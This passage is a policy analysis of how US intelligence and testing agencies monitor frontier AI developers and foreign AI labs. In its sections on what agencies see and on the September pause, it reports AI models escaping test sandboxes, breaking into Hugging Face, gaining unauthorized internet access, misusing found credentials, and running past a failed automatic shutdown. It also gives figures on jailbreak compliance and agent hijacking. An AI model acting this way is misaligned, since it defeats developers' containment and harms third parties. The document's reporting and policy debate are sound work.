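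VandeHei did not name the models or say who had told him about the rejections. "Rejected" suggests that someone had the power to refuse, which section 3 does not give to anyone. But a developer that wants government contracts, or remembers what happened to Fable 5, might treat strong advice as an order, even if an official could honestly call the scheme voluntary.

The public may already know about some of the models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would fit the description "pulled back", and the limited release on June 26 might also count. VandeHei's report adds less than it seems to if he meant these, but if he meant other models the public has never heard of, the government has been intervening much more than it has admitted.

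Two days later the NSA told Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that its work with the companies would help them develop their technology "at full speed with confidence", according to Lotz.

This broad denial does not directly answer the claim about particular models. The NSA could ask a developer to hold back one model for a month and still believe it had not slowed technology as a whole. VandeHei also attributed the rejections to the administration, which includes the Commerce Department and the White House. The NSA's denial covered only its own conduct, and it was Commerce that restricted Anthropic's models in June.

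Neither the report nor the denial establishes how many models the government held back, for how long, or whether the companies agreed. It is also unknown whether any of the models went through the classified test, or whether officials relied on export controls or some other legal power. A developer could answer some of these questions by disclosing that it delayed a model at the government's request, unless it had signed an agreement not to.

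## What intelligence agencies see inside American AI companies

The NSA can learn a lot about a model that an American company hands over. It sees much less of what happens inside the company before then, because the law restricts spying on Americans by intelligence agencies and hardly anyone is required to report to them.

### The limits on spying at home

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the basic rules for US intelligence agencies. They mainly collect foreign intelligence, meaning information about what foreign governments, organizations and people can do, intend to do or are doing. That definition includes information about a Chinese lab's next model but not about an American lab's.

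The order gives special protection to "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, except companies that a foreign government directs and controls. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore US persons, as are most of the people who run them. An agency may collect only certain categories of information about US persons, under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. For example, an NSA analyst could not tap a chief executive's phone to find out whether an American company had lost control of a model.

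Congress added another barrier with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally needs an order from a special court and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. An AI company doesn't meet that standard just by being careless, but an engineer who secretly works for a foreign government might, so the FBI could get an order to listen to him and might overhear a good deal about his employer's research.

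In 2008 Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the NSA compel American service providers to help it target foreigners abroad but barred it from targeting Americans. The NSA could probably compel an AI company that stores its users' conversations to hand over what a foreign user had typed, but this would reveal very little about the company's own experiments.

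The NSA can also learn about an American company by accident, and it may learn most about the company's secrets this way, after someone else has stolen them. For example, if the NSA intercepts a foreign spy's report on an unreleased American model, it may keep the report as foreign intelligence, though it would normally hide the company's name before sharing it with other agencies.

These rules followed abuses that Senate investigators revealed in 1975. The NSA and its predecessor had spent three decades collecting copies of telegrams sent to and from the United States, and the NSA had kept a watch list that included American antiwar activists.

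When a company gives an agency a model to test, the company has consented, and Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect information with the consent of the person concerned. The NSA does not read anyone's private communications when it tests whether a model can break into a practice network. But a company that agrees to this test has not agreed to let the agency search its servers for experiments that went wrong. Officials who improperly disclose trade secrets learned on the job commit a federal crime, which gives the company some protection after the test.

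### The lawful ways in

The agencies still have several lawful ways to learn about domestic AI, though some of the information goes first to people outside the intelligence community.

| Channel | Who receives the information first | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests | NSA | The hacking ability of models that developers submit |
| CAISI's agreements | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, sometimes before release |
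| Buying and using models | The agency that buys them | How well a model does that agency's own work |
| Company disclosures | The public, or officials the company chooses | Whatever the company has noticed and decides to tell |
| Whistleblowers | Congress, regulators, state attorneys general or the press | Events that managers have kept quiet |
| State incident reports | In California, the Office of Emergency Services | A narrow set of serious incidents |

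CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has agreements with five developers. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements cover models before and after release. The commerce secretary has made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing commercial AI.

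CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Little about them is public, but one case shows that they can be useful. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. It built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

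Intelligence agencies can get CAISI's findings without running the tests themselves. According to NIST, people from other agencies may take part in the tests, and experts from across the government regularly give feedback on evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The NSA was a founding member of the taskforce in November 2024. This access depends on the developers' cooperation. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell what it has recently found.

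An agency that only buys a model learns roughly what any other large customer does. DiMolfetta reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers in August 2026, a month after their public release. The agency can try the model on its own problems, which may be secret and unusually hard, but it sees only the finished product.

Companies sometimes tell officials more than they tell the public. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI told the White House what the model could do, and the administration asked for a limited rollout, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but wrote that it didn't think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. It is unclear how much of what OpenAI told the White House reached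 the NSA. In August, companies that had been briefed on the new testing framework still had basic questions about how long a review would take and who would see the results, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Whistleblowers can reveal information that a company doesn't disclose. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects certain employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

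Congress has more power than the NSA to demand information from AI companies, but its members have had trouble getting even simple numbers. According to a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, OpenAI did not say how often its models had obtained unauthorized internet access during training or testing. It also did not say how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had overstepped its limits, or how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone.

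### What California collects

SB 53 requires certain frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report when they deploy or substantially change a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to Fortune (2025). They have 15 days after discovering an incident to notify the Office of Emergency Services, and the law does not require them to tell the public.

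The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report this, because nobody had died and the models had escaped during a safety evaluation, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

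Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This may be the most valuable part of the law for learning what a company is doing, because it covers models that customers never get. But each company does its own assessment, and the state receives only a summary.

The law allows California to share incident reports with the federal government, after considering trade secrets and national security, but does not require it to. The NSA might therefore learn of an incident weeks after California's emergency planners do, or not learn of it at all.

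### How the NSA came to use Mythos

The NSA's best-documented access to a powerful new model came from Anthropic, a company that the NSA's parent, the Defense Department, was trying to shut out. In early 2026 the two were renegotiating a contract. The department wanted Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*.

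In February the department moved to stop doing business with Anthropic and require its own suppliers to do the same. It labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview, its most powerful model at the time, to only around 40 organizations because it considered the model too good at hacking for a wider release. It named only 12 of them, but two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using the model, and one said that others in the Defense Department were using it too. At the same time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security.

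The NSA helps protect some of the country's most sensitive systems, and other organizations were mostly using Mythos to search their own systems for weaknesses, so the agency had an obvious reason to want it. By August, the NSA was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defenses of military networks, according to New York Times reporting relayed by DiMolfetta. It was also examining how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

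The published accounts don't give the terms the NSA accepted. DiMolfetta described "carveouts" for the agency but didn't say what they allow. The terms matter because Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance, and the NSA is the department's main surveillance agency.

### Senator Warner's account

At a hearing on June 11, 2026, Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours instead of weeks. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before their release. He added "thank God it was Anthropic", according to a fuller quotation on the blog Virtual Uncle.

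The Economist printed the main claim, which social media users soon misreported as the NSA confirming a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that the government's own testers had used Mythos to probe government networks, and that there had been no outside attack. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the claim literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos "alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats.

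It is also unclear what "almost all" refers to. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that the model broke into nearly every classified system it was tested against. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reports that it broke into nearly all those managed by the NSA and Cyber Command. If the testers tried five systems and got into four, Warner's statement would be much less alarming than it sounds.

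Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so the testers presumably had to place Mythos inside them or give it a connection. Taking over a network from the inside is much easier than breaking in from abroad, but a model that can do it is still a serious problem, because a spy with an ordinary account could use it.

No agency has publicly confirmed what Warner said, and he was repeating a private conversation in support of a policy he wanted. The broad outline of his account is still believable, because Rudd would have had good reason to give the committee a serious warning, and the later report that the NSA was testing military networks with Mythos is consistent with it. Warner's remark is good evidence that the model worried the NSA, but it doesn't reliably show how many systems are at risk.

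The NSA can probably judge Mythos's hacking ability better than almost anyone outside Anthropic, because few others are allowed to try it on classified networks. But its use of the model revealed much less about how Mythos had behaved during development. In April, a researcher asked an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so and also worked out how to reach the wider internet, KQED reported.

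### Four risks

The agencies' view varies a great deal from one kind of risk to another.

| Risk | Channel most likely to show it | When | Must anyone report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | NSA and CAISI tests; the NSA's own use | Before release if the developer cooperates, otherwise after | Not the ability itself |
| Help with biological weapons | CAISI tests; the developer's safety reports | Usually close to release | Large developers must publish some risk information in California |
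| Loss of control during training or testing | The developer's own monitoring; victims; outside researchers | Minutes to months after it starts | In California, only if the incident meets a narrow definition |
| AI speeding up AI research inside a company | The developer's statements; employees | When someone decides to speak | No specific duty |

Hacking ability is the easiest of these for the NSA to see, because a test can show fairly clearly whether a model gets into a practice network. But the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 opens only before a planned release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only. OpenAI could therefore have followed the scheme fully without giving the NSA that model.

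The NSA has no comparable advantage with biological weapons. President Biden's NSM-25 called for a plan for classified tests of chemical and biological risks, but the tests in Trump's June order cover only hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have worked with OpenAI to test its safeguards against biological misuse. Such tests can show whether a model gives dangerous advice, but not whether an amateur could follow it in a laboratory. If a foreign group used an American model to plan an attack, the NSA could lawfully intercept the group's communications, but by then the group would already have the advice.

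Loss of control is harder to see because the company may not notice it either. In the July case, OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another on an internal system on May 12 and got unauthorized internet access on May 26. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not realize what it meant. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face attack only on July 20. The NSA would have learned very little by intercepting those leaders' emails in June.

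Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the intrusion, disclosed it on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI. If the report went to the FBI, which is both a police force and a member of the intelligence community, an intelligence agency heard about the attack before OpenAI knew it had caused it. OpenAI later said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them.

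The fourth risk is that AI systems take over more and more of the work of building better AI. Progress inside a company could then speed up well before outsiders saw the results. A test can measure how well a finished model writes code or designs experiments, but not how many copies the company runs, how much computing power they use or how many decisions its researchers have handed over to the AI.

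Company rules don't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California and European law, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from getting around oversight. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk does not mention faster AI research. The NSA may try to intercept a Chinese lab's discussions of how much research it has automated, but it relies on American labs to volunteer that information.

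### The September pause

OpenAI's second major containment failure of 2026 helps check the loss-of-control row. On September 20, an internal research model was working on a question in a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send an outside chatbot a request for help.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, but the public did not learn of it until September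 25.

The published accounts do not name any agency that OpenAI told about the September 20 escape. OpenAI did contact several federal agencies that month, but about other incidents. Hours before announcing the pause, it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on government websites over the summer, and it had warned the agencies involved (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). These accounts don't give the dates of the warnings.

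| Incident | Who was told | When |
|---|---|---|
| A research model reached an outside chatbot, September 20 | No agency named; the public | Public announcement on September 25 |
| Agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), summer | The SEC; the public | Date of the warning not published; public disclosure on September 25 |
| Agents used keys found online to get Census Bureau data, summer | The agency involved; the public | Date of the warning not published; public disclosure on September 25 |
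| An agent got around limits on an Australian Medicare statistics site, June | Australian authorities | September |

OpenAI contacted the SEC because its agents had used the SEC's website. OpenAI had no such reason to contact the NSA or CAISI about a model that had reached a private chatbot. The SEC said the agents had seen no nonpublic information. It isn't equipped to judge whether a research model is escaping its developer's control.

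California probably had no right to a report either. The exception for tests that provoke deception might not have applied, because the model escaped during training, but asking a chatbot for help falls far short of catastrophic harm. The agencies had not yet issued their voluntary advice on notifying the government, and the White House task force had not yet demanded immediate disclosure.

OpenAI published its report on the September 20 escape within a week, which met its own standard. Earlier in September it had promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. But one of the six incidents it disclosed with that promise dated from the previous October, so prompt reporting was new for the company. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI,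 pointed out that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

Outside researchers found some of what OpenAI had missed or not yet disclosed. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found signs that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department website. It also found unexpected activity on Justice Department, Commerce Department and state government sites, some of it not clearly OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). Transluce used publicly available web data, which the NSA could presumably also have found, though its rules on collecting information about US persons would still have applied.

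### How much deeper should the agencies look?

Supporters of deeper access can argue that the government would know little about containment failures if the companies didn't disclose them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have publicly disclosed such failures, according to KQED, but others may have had them. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". The government would then have assigned its best intelligence officers to investigate. It seems strange for them to know less about an attack because it came from an American company's software.

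The NSA also has skills that civilian agencies would struggle to copy. It could tell a company whether an escaped model had used a known hacking technique or a new one, and whether a foreign service was likely to try the same thing. A company that called the agency within an hour might contain the damage sooner.

The main objection is that an AI company's records contain not just evidence about its models but the private conversations of a huge number of people, who may have asked a chatbot about an illness or a divorce. An agency given standing access to watch for rogue models could also search the records for other things, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

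AI increases this temptation. The NSA has always collected more data than its analysts could read. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* quotes David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, as saying that AI could help it "triage so much more". The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has promised that people will "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI complies with the law. That is somewhat reassuring, but the agency would mostly be checking itself.

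The written safeguards have also weakened. NSM-25 came with a framework that banned some uses of AI in national security and required extra checks on others. NSPM-11 has no equivalent, according to EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC also objected that the new memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

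Another reason for caution is that the NSA uses hacking tools itself. If it found that a model was dangerously good at hacking, it might be less eager than a civilian regulator to have the developer remove that ability.

Civil-liberties objections apply more strongly to surveillance of AI companies than to reporting requirements. Spying on OpenAI's executives would have revealed little about the July attack before the executives themselves learned of it. OpenAI estimated that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Congress could require companies to run such monitoring and to report serious escapes within a day or two, even when they involve models the companies never plan to release.

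Those reports should go first to a civilian agency such as CAISI, which could bring in the NSA when an incident involved advanced hacking or a foreign government. Companies could normally leave out users' conversations, since officials would mainly need to know what the model did, which controls failed and whether anyone had stopped it. The NSA would learn much more about loss of control than it does now, and it would need no new power to spy on Americans. Officials would still learn little from these reports about how much AI was speeding up a company's research, so Congress would have to ask about that separately.

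## The Director of National Intelligence: foreign AI and the federal task force

US intelligence agencies are allowed to spy on a Chinese AI lab in ways the law forbids at home, but the lab won't give them an unreleased model or answer their questions. In NSPM-11, Trump made the DNI responsible for working out what foreign labs can do. Four months later, he also chose the DNI, Jay Clayton, to coordinate domestic AI policy.

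### The duty in section 4(e)

Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 directs the DNI to make foreign AI a priority for the whole intelligence community. The White House defined the subject broadly to include chips, servers and cloud services, the systems that prepare training data, the models, the measures that secure them, and the products built on them. It also includes what foreigners do with AI and how their governments regulate it.

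The section covers foreign AI that threatens American national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". It does not mention China or adversaries in general. A French developer could arguably threaten American competitiveness by winning customers from OpenAI. The agencies will presumably spend most of their effort on China, but their findings could also cover some of the allies who receive them.

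The secretary of state is to write a strategy for working with allies and sharing the DNI's findings with them. These findings could be very useful to some allies. The Netherlands, for example, controls exports of the machines that make the most advanced chips, and might tighten those controls if it learned that a buyer was supplying the Chinese military.

Allies can also offer their own intelligence. Clayton told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2026) that analysts should clearly separate what an ally believes from what the United States can verify. This matters because two allies may repeat a story from the same source, which can look like confirmation.

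Section 4(e) has no deadline and does not require a report, so the DNI could comply without publishing anything. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026), a bill that the Senate committee approved in May 2026 would require the agencies to promptly share with Congress and the relevant officials their analysis of how adversaries use advanced AI. When a senator asked Clayton to help enact the bill, he promised more generally to work with the committee on the subject.

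### How analysts assess a foreign model

Suppose the White House asks whether an imaginary Chinese company, Lantern, will have a model by August that can hack as well as the best American one. Analysts would probably start with public sources such as Lantern's research papers, job advertisements, patents and government contracts. A sudden search for engineers who can run training across tens of thousands of chips would suggest a much bigger model was coming.

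Next they would estimate Lantern's computing power. Satellite photographs and records of the local grid might show that its data center has a 30-megawatt supply. If each AI chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the building can run about 20,000 chips. If each chip can do 400 trillion operations a second and training achieves 35% of that, three months of training comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. But if Lantern uses only half the chips for the new model and trains it for two months, the total is a third as large, and satellite photographs would not show the difference.

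If Lantern has released the weights of its last model, the government can run that model on its own computers and test it. Analysts can compare it with Lantern's earlier models and project the improvement to the next one. This method is rough because a new training technique can break the trend.

Secret sources might help analysts assess the unreleased model. A Lantern employee could pass on internal test results, or the NSA could intercept a message in which an executive complains about a failed training run. Either could mislead the analysts, because the employee may exaggerate and the executive may be lowering expectations before asking for more money.

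Finally, the analysts write a judgment. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the agencies' analytic standards, defines the terms they use for probability. "Likely" means a 55% to 80% chance, and "almost certainly" means 95% to 99%. Analysts may also state their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning.

An analyst can think an event is very likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on one untested source. The directive tells analysts not to put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers confuse the two. The report on Lantern might say that the company will likely match the best American model by August, and say in the next sentence that the analysts have low confidence in this judgment. A president who read only the first sentence would get a much firmer impression than the analysts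 intended.

### Why a model is harder to count than a missile

Analysts have also miscounted missiles. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. After satellites began photographing Soviet territory, a September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet launchers able to fire at the United States at only 10 to 25. The photographs could largely settle the question because launchers are large and hard to hide.

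AI models are files, which satellites can't photograph. A satellite image can show a data center and its cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside are training a hacking model or recommending videos. An exact count of models wouldn't help much either, because a company may have dozens of unreleased versions, most of them failures, and can run thousands of copies of the best one if it has enough chips.

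Even the developer may not know everything its model can do. A missile's designers have a good idea of its range before the first launch, but an AI developer learns much of what a model can do by testing it after training, and users often find more abilities later. Better tools, or more computing time for each question, can also improve a model without further training. So a stolen document that accurately described Lantern's model in March could be out of date by May.

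### What ODNI has told the public

ODNI's main public statement on foreign AI is in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, an unclassified summary of foreign threats. The 2025 edition said that China almost certainly had a national strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030". On the directive's scale, "almost certainly" means analysts were at least 95% sure that China had such a strategy, not that they expected it to work.

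The 2025 assessment also said the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online. It said China had made progress with a fairly advanced chip manufacturing process but would have trouble producing the best chips in large numbers without machines it could not buy.

The 2026 assessment named China as the most capable competitor in AI and again said that China aims to overtake the United States by 2030. The assessment could have been more specific, since Chinese companies had released several strong models by the time it was published.

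Neither assessment estimated how many months Chinese models trailed American ones, how many advanced chips China had, or what its labs had not released. Both left out risks from American models because they cover foreign threats. They showed that China was trying hard but not how close it was, so they did not give a reader enough to judge whether the United States could slow down for safety without losing its lead.

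ODNI has good reason to leave out details that would expose a source, but it could publish a range, such as four to ten months, without doing so. The public version is also useful to officials. Before his confirmation, Clayton had not seen the classified assessments on Europe, so he cited the 2026 public edition when senators asked him about Ukraine.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

The government's most specific public evidence about Chinese models came from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1, an updated R1 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. It ran the DeepSeek models from their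 downloaded weights, not through the company's own service.

| Test | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Hijacking of AI agents | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
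| Harmful requests, using a common trick to get around safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, the American models with 8% |
| Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading ones |

The results on safeguards are relevant to a business choosing a model, but they are less useful to an intelligence analyst tracking China's progress, because a lab can build a very capable model and neglect its safeguards. The software and hacking results are a better measure of that progress, though they cover only models that DeepSeek had chosen to release.

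The Commerce Department also wanted American AI to win customers, and the White House had asked CAISI to look for Chinese propaganda in the models. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and because the weights were public, outside researchers could repeat many of the tests. They can't do that with an intelligence report.

CAISI published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026. It found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested but about eight months behind the American frontier, with abilities similar to GPT-5's. DeepSeek's own scores had made the gap look smaller. On most benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable small American model, so DeepSeek had improved on price since the previous September.

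The estimate of an eight-month gap is much more useful than anything in ODNI's assessments, although it depends on which tests CAISI chose. It covers only released models, and labs in both countries may have better ones they haven't released.

The public may not get many more such answers, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In a June letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked officials to let the center publish what it could.

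### The computing gap

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared data centers instead. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and even Huawei's best chips do less computation for the same power.

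Colossus 2 therefore has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. This ratio doesn't measure the overall gap between the United States and China, because a Chinese developer can use several data centers at home or rent foreign ones, and an American company may use a large site much of the time to serve customers instead of training models.

China can be only eight months behind with so much less computing partly because each further improvement in a model tends to take a much larger increase in computing. A large gap in chips can therefore produce a modest gap in ability. Chinese labs also have skilled researchers, published American research to draw on, and, according to the NSA's distillation advisory, answers copied from American models.

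The gap in chips may affect how widely a country can use AI more than how good its best model is. A lab with 7% of a rival's computing power might train one excellent model but be unable to run enough copies to search every important network for flaws. Analysts who assess only the quality of the best Chinese model would miss this limit.

### What secret sources could add

Public evidence about released models and large buildings is quite good. Secret sources could help most in learning what a Chinese lab has not released and what the Chinese government plans to do with it.

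| Question | Open evidence | What secret sources could add |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the best model? | Tests of released models | Internal test scores for unreleased ones |
| How many chips does a lab have? | Company statements, satellite images, trade records | Smuggling records, hidden contracts, inventories |
| Does the military use the model? | Tenders and research papers | Orders, training manuals, reports from exercises |
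| Does the government direct the lab? | Laws, subsidies, public appointments | Private instructions from officials |
| Has the lab lost control of a model? | Whatever the lab discloses | Internal messages about the incident |

Intelligence agencies rarely learn of a lab's control failures in time to help, but a warning could still be valuable. If a Chinese model escaped and began attacking foreign computers, American officials might at first mistake this for a deliberate attack by the Chinese government. An intercepted message showing engineers trying to stop the model could prevent a dangerous response.

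The agencies may have lost some access in 2026. In written answers to senators that July, Clayton described an "unprecedented lapse" in section 702, the law the NSA uses to demand data from American service providers. He said section 702 accounted for 63% of the President's Daily Brief, the president's regular intelligence summary. A lapse would limit collection more against chip smugglers in other countries who use American email than against a lab whose staff communicate entirely on Chinese services. The agencies may be able to continue some collection for a time under earlier court approvals.

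ODNI also has fewer people to analyze what the agencies collect. Tulsi Gabbard, Clayton's predecessor, cut its staff heavily and abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which studied long-term trends, including technology. The group belonged to the National Intelligence Council, which combines the agencies' views on the hardest questions. In a question to Clayton, Senator Michael Bennet called the council's staffing "depleted". Clayton promised to review the council but did not commit to restoring the group, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

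The CIA and other agencies have their own AI analysts, so these cuts have not ended the work. But someone has to compare a CIA source's account with the NSA's intercepts and the Energy Department's knowledge of computing, and Congress created ODNI to do that kind of work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Clayton came to the job from law and finance. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He was the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan when Trump nominated him as DNI in June 2026. He was a more conventional choice than the person Trump had picked a week earlier, according to PBS's *What to know about Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton acknowledged in his written answers that he had never directly managed intelligence activities.

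At his confirmation hearing in July, he argued that the agencies should pay more attention to China's economic challenge, AI and other new technologies, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus*. At the SEC, he had worked on the risks that Chinese companies posed to American investors.

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced on social media that Clayton would lead a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its deadline is 120 days after the announcement, or about February 1, 2027. The week before the announcement, Trump had hosted AI executives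 at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself.

The announcement did not give the task force any new legal powers, so it has to rely on those its members already have.

| Member | Other job | What he can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | DNI | Intelligence on foreign AI and threats to American companies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection law, including action against misleading claims about safety |
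| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer of the Defense Department | Influence over how the military buys and uses AI |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Faster federal hiring of technical staff |

Kupor is probably on the list because the government badly needs people who understand frontier models. In NSPM-11, the White House had already told his office to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems.

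Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies. That is a wide range for an intelligence chief to consult, and few of these people have security clearances.

The task force's best-documented step so far is its demand that developers disclose incidents immediately. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that Clayton had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington. The task force was then barely two weeks old, so those marks were mainly a judgment of his competence and manner.

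The press has used several names for the group. Fortune and ABC News published the same Associated Press story, but Fortune's headline called the group the "Super Intelligence Force", while ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) used "a new federal AI task force". Combs (2026) combined the two terms in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*. Riley (2026) also gave Clayton an informal title in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*.

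### An intelligence chief in charge of domestic policy

Supporters of Clayton's appointment can point first to his access to classified intelligence. Domestic AI policy depends partly on what foreign rivals are doing. Officials deciding whether to delay an American model, for example, need to know whether a Chinese lab is about to release a similar one. Clayton can read the intelligence, question the analysts and brief the president without waiting for another department to pass it on.

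He can also get answers from the NSA more easily than most civilian officials. He shares responsibility for the agency with the defense secretary, and federal law gives the DNI broad access to national intelligence. That access probably covers the results of the NSA's tests on dangerous American models, although Executive Order 14409 gives him no part in the testing. If the NSA found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks, Clayton could warn the rest of the task force, even if he couldn't share every detail.

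Clayton's experience at the SEC may be even more relevant. The SEC makes companies disclose bad news they would prefer to keep quiet, and the task force wants AI developers to do something similar. But this is a reason to choose Clayton, not a reason to give the job to whoever is DNI.

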